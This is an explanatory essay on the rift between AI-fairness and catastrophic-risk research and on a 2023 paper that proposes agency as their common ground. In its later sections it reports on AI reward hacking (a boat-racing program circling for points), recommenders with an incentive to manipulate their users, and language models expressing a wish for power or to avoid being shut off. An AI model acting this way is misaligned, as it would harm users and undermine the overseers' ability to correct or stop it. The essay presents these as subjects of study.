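# Agency as Common Ground between Algorithmic-Fairness and Catastrophic-Risk Research

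## Who are the two research communities, and what divides them?

Two research communities focus on different kinds of harm from artificial intelligence. Algorithmic-fairness research, commonly called AI ethics and known to insiders as FATE (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics), deals mostly with harms that deployed systems cause now, such as a hiring program turning down qualified women. Catastrophic-risk research, better known as AI safety, tries to prevent very large or irreversible harm from advanced AI. That includes loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop a system. Some researchers think that a sufficiently capable system could escape human control and kill everyone.

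"Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems", a paper by Alan Chan and 21 co-authors, offered the two communities a shared subject in agency. It appeared in June 2023 at FAccT, the main conference on algorithmic fairness. Agency here means, roughly, how far a system pursues goals, plans ahead and acts on the world without detailed instructions or a person in between. It comes in degrees and implies neither consciousness nor moral responsibility. The paper used the concept to connect harms that algorithms already cause with harms from systems beyond human control. The communities studying these two kinds of harm had different intellectual origins and different funders, and they were arguing in public by the time the paper appeared.

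### Fairness research

Fairness research drew on work in algorithmic bias, critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies (the study of how societies make and use technology). Its practitioners tend to look outside the machine for the cause of a bad output. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* describes them as asking whose values a system's objective represents, who is responsible for the harm it causes, and which past inequalities its data carry forward.

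A well-known example is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They collected photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians from three African and three European countries, labelled each by gender and skin type, and ran them through three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from the face. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, a gap that a single accuracy figure for the whole set would not have shown.

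*Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, 2022) describes FAccT as the field's central venue. FAccT and its sister conference on AI, ethics and society, AIES, both date from 2018, and *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) counted 1,770 papers from the two by July 2025. Universities house much of this work, and foundations fund some of the rest. Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, for instance, started in 2021 with $3.7 million from the Ford and MacArthur foundations and others.

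### Catastrophic-risk research

Catastrophic-risk research began largely outside universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. In 2003, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom described a thought experiment about a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything within reach into them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell opened a centre at Berkeley in 2016. Most academics nevertheless dismissed the subject as "very fringe" until quite recently, the AI professor David Krueger recalls in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

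*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned the philosophers' worry into an engineering agenda. Its five problems were:

- negative side effects, the damage a system does on the way to its goal;
- reward hacking, or collecting the reward without doing the task;
- scalable oversight, meaning supervision of work that people lack the time or skill to check;
- safe exploration, which is learning without trying disastrous actions;
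- robustness to distributional shift, or sensible behaviour in conditions unlike those of training.

OpenAI researchers reported a small case of reward hacking the same year. They trained a program on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, which the game gives for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the boat could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average. The case harmed nobody, but it matters to catastrophic-risk researchers as a model of what the same mistake might do in a system with real power. Much of their work anticipates harm in this way.

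No peer-reviewed conference is devoted exclusively to the field. To assemble a comparable body of papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to add work from 35 organisations and some individual researchers to an earlier dataset. Much discussion happens in preprints and on the web forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* identifies career advising, forecasting and prize competitions as other practices that hold the community together. When Krueger asked researchers outside academia why they skipped the usual venues, one common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

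Much of the money for catastrophic-risk research comes from donors close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and ranks AI among the gravest threats to humanity's survival. The movement's best-known funder in this area, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million to groups working on transformative AI since January 2024, according to Transformer. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. AI companies employ many of the researchers these donors don't fund, and fairness researchers have noticed this.

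Catastrophic-risk and fairness researchers tend to diagnose the same biased hiring program differently, though both diagnoses can be right at once. A catastrophic-risk researcher will suspect that the objective was badly specified, so the program learned to imitate past decisions when its owners wanted good ones. A fairness researcher will ask who made those past decisions, who chose to automate them, and what a rejected applicant can do about it.

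### The trouble with counting two camps

Many people fit neither description. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) set out the two stereotypes at length in order to challenge them. They point out that the usual labels are misleading. "Near-term" is wrong for bias, which will persist for the foreseeable future, and "long-term" is wrong for loss of control, which could do serious damage within a decade. The labels "ethics" and "safety" don't separate the two groups either, because longtermism, the view that people in the far future count as much as people alive today, is itself an ethical position, and being arrested because of a faulty algorithmic match is a safety problem.

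Their main argument is that people disagree on many separate questions, including whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether intelligence can be quantified, whether open release of powerful models poses a serious risk, and whether the concentration of power in AI companies is undemocratic. Answers may correlate with camp, but many people hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype. Accelerationists, security professionals, regulators, open-source developers and people outside the rich countries all have a stake but don't clearly belong to either camp. Journalists have had similar trouble classifying the participants. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023), on Schneier on Security, identifies three groups, while *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, presents a range of competing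 voices. There are also disagreements within the camps. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) wants "humanists" to take the lead from effective altruists, whose movement Williams believes has grown too close to the companies.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) is a good test case. It is about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. But it discusses how AI that already exists, without any superintelligence, might worsen dangers from other sources such as nuclear war and climate change. It was published at AIES, one of the two main fairness venues.

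Bristow and colleagues leave some real differences between the communities unresolved. The deepest is probably over how likely uncontrollable AI is. Catastrophic-risk researchers generally expected it to become possible if development continued, while fairness researchers generally thought the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. The catastrophic-risk agenda also leans utilitarian and counts everyone, including future generations, whereas the fairness agenda gives priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Fairness researchers hold developers responsible for addressing the root problems, even though they regard those problems as social and therefore very hard. Catastrophic-risk researchers regard the problems as technical and within developers' reach, but doubt that developers can resist the pressures of competition and geopolitics.

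Co-authorship records show two distinct clusters of researchers with few links between them, but the camp a researcher belongs to is a poor guide to what they believe. The term "community" is still useful in the looser sense of people who work together.

### Distraction, and the complaint in reverse

The objection fairness researchers raise most often is the distraction argument, that attention to speculative future risks takes resources and concern away from present harms. They argue that talent, money and political attention are finite, and that the people who lose out when these go to hypothetical catastrophes are disproportionately members of marginalised groups. Critics add that talk of extinction benefits AI companies, because it makes their products sound powerful and steers regulators towards machines that do not exist yet and away from copyright, labour and surveillance. A June 2023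 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, made the distraction argument and urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Experiments have partly answered whether concern about one kind of AI risk reduces concern about another. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each participant in a treatment group read five headlines with short lead texts, either about existential risks, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome is, and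 how large its impact would be.

If the distraction argument holds for individuals, people who have just read about extinction should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does. The table gives the differences.

| Effect of existential-risk headlines on ratings of | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not measured | +0.25* |
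| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

*Statistically significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple tests.*

The headlines made existential harm seem more achievable. The only result suggesting that they distracted people from immediate harm was a fall of 0.42 in its perceived impact in Study 2. This narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051), and the larger Study 3 did not reproduce it. In every group of Study 3, participants also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms, and more likely to cause them, than existential ones. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which tested campaign messages on 1,063 people, is consistent with this. Existential risk was the least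 mobilising theme in every demographic group, and jobs and children did best. A message that moves so few people seems unlikely to reduce the public's concern for other issues.

Five headlines in one sitting are limited exposure, though, and the people who complain of distraction are mostly concerned with ministries, foundations and newspapers, which Hoes and Gilardi did not measure. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the question of agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention. The little evidence on institutions is indirect. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, reports that Erich Grunewald looked at various indicators of attention and resources for AI ethics and found a substantial increase over 2023, when existential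 risk was all over the news. That increase is hard to reconcile with a fixed pool of attention, but it does not show that one subject helped the other, because ChatGPT's success could have drawn attention to both.

Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mainly on the catastrophic-risk side, expected to find each community telling the other to be quiet, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from fairness researchers. Catastrophic-risk researchers complain instead that their critics dismiss the possibility of losing control of AI without giving reasons. They also say that fixing bias alone may be futile in the face of a catastrophe.

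They also complain that recommendations from fairness research can be hard to turn into engineering, an objection Roytburg and Miller call the Scoping Argument. An engineer who hears that a model should serve justice, or include marginalised people, still has to decide what to change in the training data or the code. The objection is fair, but it applies much more to structural critique than to a study like *Gender Shades*, which gives a company an error rate to reduce. It also holds only if the remedy belongs inside the model, which many fairness researchers deny. If the right response to a welfare-fraud detector is an appeals process, or no detector at all, then leaving out code changes is not a flaw in the advice.

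### The letters of 2023

Specialists knew about the disagreements between the two communities before most people had heard of either field. In November 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had recently begun working on safety at OpenAI, told an audience that the two communities "despise each other" and compared them to Monty Python's rival Judean liberation fronts. A much larger audience learned of the divide four months later.

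On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It had 27,565 signatures by early May. The letter's concerns ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to nonhuman minds that might replace humanity. Its demands included audits, watermarks and liability for harm, which many fairness researchers could have supported. It cited twelve works for the claim that AI can pose profound risks. One was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a critique of ever-larger language models that Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell presented at FAccT in 2021. The paper contributed to Google's decision to fire Gebru, according to Fortune (2023).

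Its authors criticized the letter for which it was cited. Mitchell told Reuters, for *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have", and that the letter's account of AI benefited the institute's supporters. Bender called some of the letter's claims "unhinged". Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose paper with Bucknall was also among the twelve, objected that AI need not reach human-level intelligence to make existential risks worse. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that both short-term and long-term risks deserved serious attention, and that citing people for one sentence did not mean they endorsed the whole letter.

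In a joint statement, the *Stochastic Parrots* authors blamed AI's harms on the people and companies that deploy automated systems, and asked regulators for transparency, accountability and protection against exploitative labour practices. At the end of May, a one-sentence statement came from the catastrophic-risk side, in which leading AI scientists and company heads declared the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About two weeks later, Chan and his co-authors presented a paper on the agency of algorithms at the conference where *Stochastic Parrots* had appeared. It was an awkward time to tell that audience that algorithms have agency, even in a narrow sense.

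### Three senses of bridging

People who want to end the quarrel usually talk of building bridges, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say can mean three things. Bridging communities means linking the people through joint projects, institutions and venues where they engage with each other. A conference with fairness and safety tracks whose audiences never mix would not count; Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this compartmentalised coexistence. Bridging worldviews means reconciling moral and political commitments, such as concern for all future generations and priority for those worst off today. Bridging problems means finding questions that both communities have reason to study, such as why nobody can explain a model's decision or who should oversee its use.

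Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue that the two communities should work on shared problems. They expect this to bring the communities into contact, though they did not test that expectation, and they do not address how to reconcile the communities' values. Shared problems do not guarantee contact or agreement on values, since researchers could agree that agency is worth studying and still publish with the same colleagues, for the same reasons as before.

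## How does the agency framework connect present harms to loss of control?

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) connects present harms to loss of control by treating both as possible results of delegating tasks to algorithms. The more decisions people leave to an algorithm about how to do a task, the more agency it has, in the paper's narrow sense. A landlord who lets a program recommend the rent has given up a little control. People who could no longer correct or stop a system would have lost nearly all of it. Chan and colleagues' argument relies on something like the claim that both cases lie on one continuum, ordered by agency, though they never state it as a thesis.

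Chan and colleagues deliberately chose a contentious word, "agency". They think machine-learning systems respond to data and users in ways that can easily lead to outcomes nobody foresaw, and that this is overlooked when writers on accountability assume, as they often do, that developers control what their programs do. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, for example, wrote in 2017 that the people who design computational artefacts control how those artefacts behave. Chan and colleagues also distinguish agency from bugs. An agentic program can work as trained and still do harm, because nobody specified how it should reach its goal.

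### The four characteristics

Chan and colleagues don't say where agents begin. They list four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- underspecification: how far the system can accomplish a goal that its designers or operators provide, without concrete instructions on how to do so;
- directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening;
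- goal-directedness: how far its makers designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective;
- long-term planning: how far its makers designed or trained it to make decisions that depend on one another over time in pursuit of a goal, to make predictions over a long time horizon, or both.

The list has no weights and no rule for combining the four into a score. The intuition behind the list comes from principal-agent theory, the branch of economics about delegation. A principal, such as a company's owner, gives a task to an agent, such as a manager. The agent acts on the principal's behalf, sometimes over years, and decides how to do the work. Because the agent has different information and incentives, the principal may not get what they wanted. Chan and colleagues treat humans as the principal and algorithmic systems as the agent.

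Chan and colleagues use a literature review as their worked example. With a search engine, a person types the queries, clicks on results, reads the papers, follows their bibliographies, takes notes and edits the text. Given only the topic, a more agentic system searches the internet and compiles the document itself. WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions by browsing the web, could already do this to some extent. Chan and colleagues do not rate the two systems on each characteristic, but their description suggests the following comparison.

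| Characteristic | Search engine | System that compiles the review |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | The user chooses every query and every paper | The user supplies a topic |
| Directness of impact | A person looks at each result before anything happens | No person intervenes until the review is finished |
| Goal-directedness | Ranks pages by a measure of relevance | Perhaps no higher, since it too may be trained towards a measurable score |
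| Long-term planning | Can treat each query separately | What it opens next depends on what it has found |

The user of the second system does not need to say which papers are relevant and, according to Chan and colleagues, would not be able to. This saves the user work but also removes the chance to correct the system along the way. For example, the user might never find out if the system ignored every paper in French.

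The definitions of goal-directedness and long-term planning above fit some systems better than others because they depend on what a system's makers designed or trained it to do. Developers train language models to predict the next piece of text, but some of these models turned out to be able to reason in steps. Chan and colleagues discuss this as emergent agency but do not change their definitions to include it. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of agentic systems, adopts all four characteristics as a loose description and rewords these definitions to avoid the problem. It describes a goal-directed system as one that acts as if it were pursuing an objective, and a planning system as one that can construct and execute plans, whatever its makers intended.

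### Factory robots and automated decisions

Agency in this sense differs from autonomy, which roboticists define as running for a long time without a human operator. Many factory robots are highly autonomous, but Chan and colleagues say they lack agency because they work strictly within the factory and affect only what they are supposed to affect, such as the car they are assembling. That verdict is oddly absolute, since the framework treats agency as a matter of degree. Still, the example shows why running unattended is not enough for agency. A welding robot can run all night without an operator, but it follows movements that an engineer programmed in advance, so it can do little that would surprise anyone.

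Automated decision-making, in which algorithms make decisions or carry out policies without human intervention, is the related idea that matters most for fairness research. Researchers had studied it for years in courts, hospitals, public services and recommendation feeds. Chan and colleagues accept that many of its harms also apply to agentic systems, and call their work a continuation of this research.

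They name two differences between agency and automated decision-making. First, agency emphasises the lack of low-level instructions, whereas automated decision-making can follow such instructions exactly, as when a benefits office automates a fixed formula. Second, their work concerns systems whose agency is increasing, especially those trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. They have in mind systems that could act in open-ended environments over long periods without intervention. They say research on automated decision-making had not concentrated on these systems because nobody had yet deployed them widely. Elsewhere they report that Meta, YouTube and Spotify already ran recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, which is compatible with that explanation only if a video feed counts as a fairly closed environment.

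### Why they expected agency to increase

The agency framework would give fairness researchers little reason to look ahead if systems were going to stay as they were in 2023, so Chan and colleagues spend a third of their argument on the trend toward more agentic systems. In research, DreamerV3 had learned to collect diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* without human demonstrations, and Cicero had reached human level at *Diplomacy*, a board game in which players negotiate in ordinary language. In industry, Google had used reinforcement learning to control data-centre cooling, and Amazon had applied it to supply chains. AutoGPT, a program that anyone could run, chained calls to GPT-4 to pursue a goal on the user's computer.

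They expected the trend to continue for several reasons. A system that needs less supervision is cheaper to run, and one that is free to choose its method can find better solutions than its designers would have. For the second point, they cited move 37 by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which baffled observers in its winning match against the champion Lee Sedol. Armed forces may fear falling behind rivals whose weapons don't wait for human decisions. Scientists want the prestige, and regulators had imposed few restrictions. Agency might also emerge from general improvements even if nobody tried to build it.

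They predicted only that training larger models on more data would probably produce "appreciably more agentic" systems without any major breakthrough. That forecast has held up well. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) included only systems that could pursue high-level objectives, such as "make money", by planning ahead and breaking the goal into subgoals, and it documented such systems already in use by the end of 2025.

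### From rents to shutdown

The harms range from damage that fairness researchers would recognise to systems that resist their operators. Evidence gradually becomes scarcer towards the latter, but each category includes both harms that had already happened and harms that might happen.

**Systemic and delayed harms** come first. A systemic harm is pervasive in society, and a delayed one appears some time after its cause. Decisions that each look trivial can produce both, which makes the harms hard to notice and reverse. The example is YieldStar, a program that recommended rents to landlords across the United States. Heather Vogell, Haru Coryne and Ryan Little reported for ProPublica in 2022 that its owner, RealPage, advertised that it could help landlords "outperform the market 3% to 7%", but also that its effect on soaring rents was hard to separate from that of a housing shortage. Chan and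 colleagues accordingly wrote only that it "might have significantly contributed" to the increase. By November 2026 a federal court had approved a settlement worth nearly $360 million to renters (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settlement does not establish how much the software added to anyone's rent.

Social media is the next example, and the first in which Chan and colleagues move from documented to anticipated harm. Researchers had linked the platforms to depression, polarisation and fake news, though Chan and colleagues admit that the evidence is mixed and that many of these harms don't involve algorithms trained to act over long periods. They then argue that recommenders that do plan ahead have an incentive to change their users.

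Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had described how this could work in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. A recommender receives data x, which includes its users, and predicts y, such as their interest in an article. It can alter P(x), the mix of users, for instance by showing inflammatory content that attracts people with extreme views and drives moderates away. It can also alter P(y|x), the interests of a given user, because seeing a fake news story makes people more inclined to believe it, and so presumably more interested in similar stories. If the system's score depends on accurate predictions, making people more predictable will raise it just as well as modelling them better.

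The evidence for this came from artificial settings. Krueger later described a synthetic recommendation system that made its users more predictable when it was supposed to find them the best content. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues estimated, before deployment, how a recommender would change simulated users' preferences. They showed that a penalty kept those changes much closer to a range they had defined as safe. They hoped the method would work on real data, but noted that there is no ground truth for human preferences to check it against.

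So the incentive was plausible and this type of system was in use, but nobody had shown that a deployed recommender manipulated its users in this way. Chan and colleagues call measuring the problem in real systems an open question. Of the three studies they cite for the incentive, two are by members of their team. The third is by Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later co-wrote the study of the divide with Gyevnár.

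**Collective disempowerment** is the second category. Fairness researchers had studied how automated decisions take power from individuals, such as a defendant kept in jail because of a risk score. Chan and colleagues extend the concern to collective self-governance, by which they mean the capacity of a community, whether a village or humanity as a whole, to decide together how to run itself.

One way to lose that capacity is for institutions to leave more and more decisions to agentic systems until humans no longer hold power. It would then matter a great deal whether the systems did what people wanted, and they might not. Correct objectives are difficult to write down, and a system trained on the right objective may still do something else in new surroundings. Different groups also want different things. And since each decision would be part of a long plan, examining it alone would not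 reveal the reasons for it.

This last difficulty is political as well as technical. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that legitimate authority requires people to understand why decisions are made, because their consent has no moral force otherwise. If he is right, a system that nobody understood would lack legitimacy even if its policies were excellent. People could therefore lose control, in an important sense, without any AI system acting against them. That makes this step a more natural link between the two communities than extinction, but it was still a projection in 2023, when algorithms influenced criminal sentencing and benefits but did not govern any country.

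Power could instead concentrate in what the sociologists Jenna Burrell and Marion Fourcade call the coding elite: software developers, technology executives, investors and computer science professors, who move easily between these roles. Chan and colleagues give two reasons why agentic systems would strengthen this group. Companies already produced most large-scale machine-learning results, and since scale is a fairly dependable way to increase agency, they would probably build the most agentic systems and profit most from them. Such systems could also take over work that algorithms could not yet do, such as running a business or setting national economic policy, giving their owners influence over more of society.

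The concentration of corporate power was documented, while its growth through more agentic systems was a forecast. The two forms of disempowerment are in some tension, because a few people cannot hold power that all humans have lost. But one could lead to the other. A company might gain enormous influence through systems it controls and later lose control of them.

The final category, **harms that have yet to be identified**, contains the two ideas closest to traditional catastrophic-risk research. The first is reward hacking. Chan and colleagues use the example of the boat-racing program that circled a lagoon for points. They also cite a 2022 finding by Alexander Pan and colleagues that reward hacking can increase abruptly as models become larger or train for longer, because a more capable model is better at finding loopholes. Chan and colleagues expect much worse results in finance, health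 care or law. They add that companies might knowingly deploy such systems if the harm would fall on other people, a criticism that a fairness researcher could also make of many existing products.

The second idea is the instrumental goal, a goal that is useful as a step towards another one. Some instrumental goals, such as money and power over other people, are convergent, meaning that they help with almost any final goal. A system might therefore pursue power without being asked to, because power would help it do what people did ask. This step brings the paper to loss of control as catastrophic-risk researchers usually describe it.

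The evidence for this was thin in 2023. Ethan Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that more reinforcement learning could make a language model more likely to express a wish to acquire wealth or to persuade its operator not to shut it off. Chan and colleagues reason that reinforcement learning plausibly increases a model's agency, so greater agency may bring more of these goals. They caution against overstating this, since expressing a goal is different from pursuing it. The argument thus starts from rents charged to real tenants but ends by relying on a video game and on what language models write about themselves.

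### What the authors wanted

The text is addressed to fairness researchers throughout and doesn't present itself as an attempt by one community to make peace with the other. The introduction describes the work as continuing fairness researchers' efforts to anticipate harm, the chapter on harms explains why these are especially important for the FATE community, and the proposals for future work build on tools from fairness research, such as audits. None of the three stated contributions mentions catastrophic-risk researchers, though the keywords include both "safety" and "FATE".

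The clearest statement of a wish to join the two fields is in Chan's biography at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, which mentions an interest in "bridging AI safety and AI ethics". Readers have to infer any wider intention from the design of the argument and from what its leaders said elsewhere.

Three authors, Chan, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, made major contributions to the project's direction and framing. Each explains why they care about "AI existential safety" in an undated profile (*Alan Chan*, *David Krueger* and *Tegan Maharaj*) on the website of the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the pause letter. Chan puts the chance of artificial general intelligence before 2035 at more than 30%, and wants tests that would convince people of the danger. For example, Chan suggests a threshold for a trait such as non-myopia, roughly the tendency to plan ahead,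 above which nobody would deploy a model. The agency paper tentatively suggests a similar limit on agency as a whole.

Krueger calls existential safety the primary goal of all his work, and asks whether systems could plan over long periods without developing dangerous instrumental goals. His example is manipulating the users of a recommender, so his profile links the same harms as the paper. Maharaj starts from the damage humans have done to the earth's ecosystems, and worries that AI could change things even faster, with less understanding and control. Her research interests include audits by outsiders and polarisation in content recommendation, which would suit either fairness or catastrophic-risk research.

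Krueger was also more direct about the paper with a different audience. In the November 2023 University of Cambridge interview *How can AI safety research reduce the risks of AI?*, he said that the team used agency to describe systems "not fully under human control", and called this potentially catastrophic if a system's goal were at odds with human existence. The paper includes the point about control but does not openly conclude that the result could be catastrophic. Its leaders most likely wanted to interest fairness researchers in problems that lead towards loss of control, and started from harms those researchers already took seriously. This is an inference about three people in a team of 22.

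### Who wrote and funded the paper

Fourteen of the 22 authors were at the University of Cambridge, seven were at Canadian institutions, including Mila in Montreal, and Micah Carroll was at Berkeley. None listed a company affiliation. The team had close ties to catastrophic-risk research. John Burden belonged to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which lists Chan and colleagues' paper on its website. Carroll worked at CHAI, the Berkeley centre that Stuart Russell founded, and three other authors had been interns there, according to the centre's own summary, *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023). Krueger was one of Chan's two doctoral advisers, according to MATS's *Alan Chan*.

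Fairness research was also represented among the authors. Shalaleh Rismani had helped write a taxonomy of the social harms of algorithms, and Adrian Weller had studied the regulation of algorithmic tools in British criminal justice. However, neither is listed as a major contributor to the paper's framing or writing. The people who set its direction came to the subject mainly through existential risk, but people can work in both fields, and CSER, the Cambridge centre, describes Krueger's own research as covering AI ethics as well as safety.

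The paper's acknowledgements list funding for four authors, and a FAccT reader who distrusted effective altruism could find the paper's connection to it there. Chan had money from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and from the Effective Ventures Foundation, a charity that housed several effective altruist projects. Yawen Duan had support from Longview Philanthropy, which also has roots in effective altruism. Weller held a Turing AI Fellowship, funded by a British research council, and had support from the Leverhulme Trust. Katherine Collins had a Marshall Scholarship and money from the Cambridge Trust.

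## What does the framing concede to each side?

Chan and colleagues concede a good deal to both sides. Their agency paper can be read as a bargain in which each community has its main concerns heard and accepts something it had resisted, though they never call it that.

| Conceded to | Point | What Chan and colleagues write |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness research | Harm falls unequally | The harms often affect "marginalized or unconsidered stakeholders" |
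| Fairness research | People remain responsible | Calling a system an agent "in no way shifts moral responsibility from humans" |
| Fairness research | Causes are structural | Economic incentives and company culture matter as well as individual developers |
| Fairness research | Technology is not destiny | Handing power to algorithms would be "a result of collective human decisions" |
| Fairness research | Its tools are a good starting point | The proposals include audits, model cards and bans on particular uses |
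| Catastrophic-risk research | Developers lack full control | Machine-learning systems "are not fully under human control" |
| Catastrophic-risk research | Waiting for harm is a mistake | Researchers should not understate what models "may be capable of doing in the near future" |
| Catastrophic-risk research | Scale is likely to raise agency | Larger models with more data will probably act over longer periods with less intervention |
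| Catastrophic-risk research | Power-seeking deserves concern | A system that sought power over others "would be concerning", though the evidence is early |

The framing concedes mostly moral and political points to fairness research, and few catastrophic-risk researchers would dispute them. A person can believe both that AI might kill everyone and that its present harms fall hardest on the poor. The framing concedes to catastrophic-risk research a set of claims about how learned systems behave, some of which many fairness researchers doubted in 2023. Fairness research therefore seems to give up more. But the paper never mentions human extinction, which is a concession by catastrophic-risk research that is harder to see because it is an omission.

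### Does calling a system an agent excuse its makers?

Critics of the word "agent" fear that it lets companies shift blame to their AI systems. Chan and colleagues single out for disagreement the version of this argument in Johnson and Verdicchio's *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017). But Johnson and Verdicchio accept that machines can be autonomous in a limited sense, and even describe AI research as designing machines that can reach a goal without a programmer specifying every step. That is close to what Chan and colleagues mean by underspecification.

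Johnson and Verdicchio deny that machines escape human control when they are hard to predict. They argue that a machine is hard to predict when people don't know its inputs or code, but that its programming and hardware still limit what it can do. Nobody can say exactly where a Roomba vacuum will go next, but it won't climb the walls. Microsoft's Twitter bot learned racial slurs from users, but it didn't learn to use internet banking.

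Johnson and Verdicchio use the term "sociotechnical blindness" for overlooking the people and decisions behind an AI system. One of their main examples is a thought experiment by Steve Omohundro, in which a chess-playing robot kills a person who tries to unplug it. They answer that somebody would first have to give the robot a weapon, or an arm that could hold one, and the software to control it. Whoever released such a robot, they say, would be responsible for the consequences. Chan and colleagues agree about responsibility, but they side with Omohundro on another point, citing him for the idea that many different goals lead to seeking power.

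Daniel Leufer's website AI Myths makes a similar complaint about the press. One headline asks whether we should let AI design cities, but the story is about researchers who used machine learning to analyse which streets people find beautiful and then to edit pictures of the ugly ones. Readers who know this can ask who rated the streets. If the raters were mostly young, white and middle-class, the program could further gentrification, but few readers will think of the raters if they believe an AI came up with the designs by itself. Talk of AI agency also hides workers, such as the people who listen to users' recordings to improve voice assistants. *The six capacities of responsible autonomy* (2026) raises the objection again, arguing that attributing agency can turn a failure of human engineering and oversight into "a property of the artefact".

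Chan and colleagues "strongly agree" with Leufer's points but reach the opposite conclusion, that agency in their narrow sense is real and increasingly important. They argue that people who think algorithms cannot possibly have agency will never recognise when they are giving up their own. This overstates the need for the word "agency". Johnson and Verdicchio also start from delegation, and ask about the social consequences of having a machine perform a given task. A tenant can notice that a program now sets the rent instead of the landlord, even if the tenant doesn't call the program an agent.

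Chan and colleagues have a stronger case about control. Limits on what a machine can do are reassuring only if they are narrow, as a Roomba's are. They mention ACT-1, a system then in development that could purportedly carry out any task on a computer, such as finding and buying an item online, from one typed command. Whoever connected the program to a browser is responsible for that choice, but a browser gives access to almost everything, including internet banking, so it is hard to predict from the program's limits what it will do. Johnson and Verdicchio themselves acknowledge that a robot could acquire the instruction to pull a trigger through machine learning. In that case no person wrote the instruction, and saying that the designers control the robot means little more than that they built it.

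### Does a principal answer for an agent?

Chan and colleagues draw on principal-agent theory to address responsibility. They point out that a principal can be responsible for an agent, as when an employer is liable for negligent hiring after an employee causes harm. They also cite a survey about fictional robots in which respondents tended to hold the developers, not the machines, morally responsible. The survey is some evidence that talk of agents need not confuse the public, but it does not show what a company's lawyers will argue.

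Negligent hiring is an awkward analogy because the injured person has to show that the employer was careless and should have known better. Chan and colleagues emphasise that learned systems easily produce outcomes nobody foresaw, and carelessness about an unforeseen outcome is hard to prove. Johnson and Verdicchio discuss an example from Andreas Matthias, who introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. A robot dog learns that galloping saves battery power, and it injures a small child while galloping around an apartment.

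*Instrumental Robots* (2020) describes a responsibility gap in which the machine cannot be responsible because it is not a moral agent, and no person seems to be responsible either, although somebody ought to be. Johnson and Verdicchio think the gap is an illusion, since the designers of a robot dog, for example, should have programmed it to avoid obstacles. Their argument is convincing for the dog but less so for a system with so many possible actions that its designers cannot list the dangerous ones in advance.

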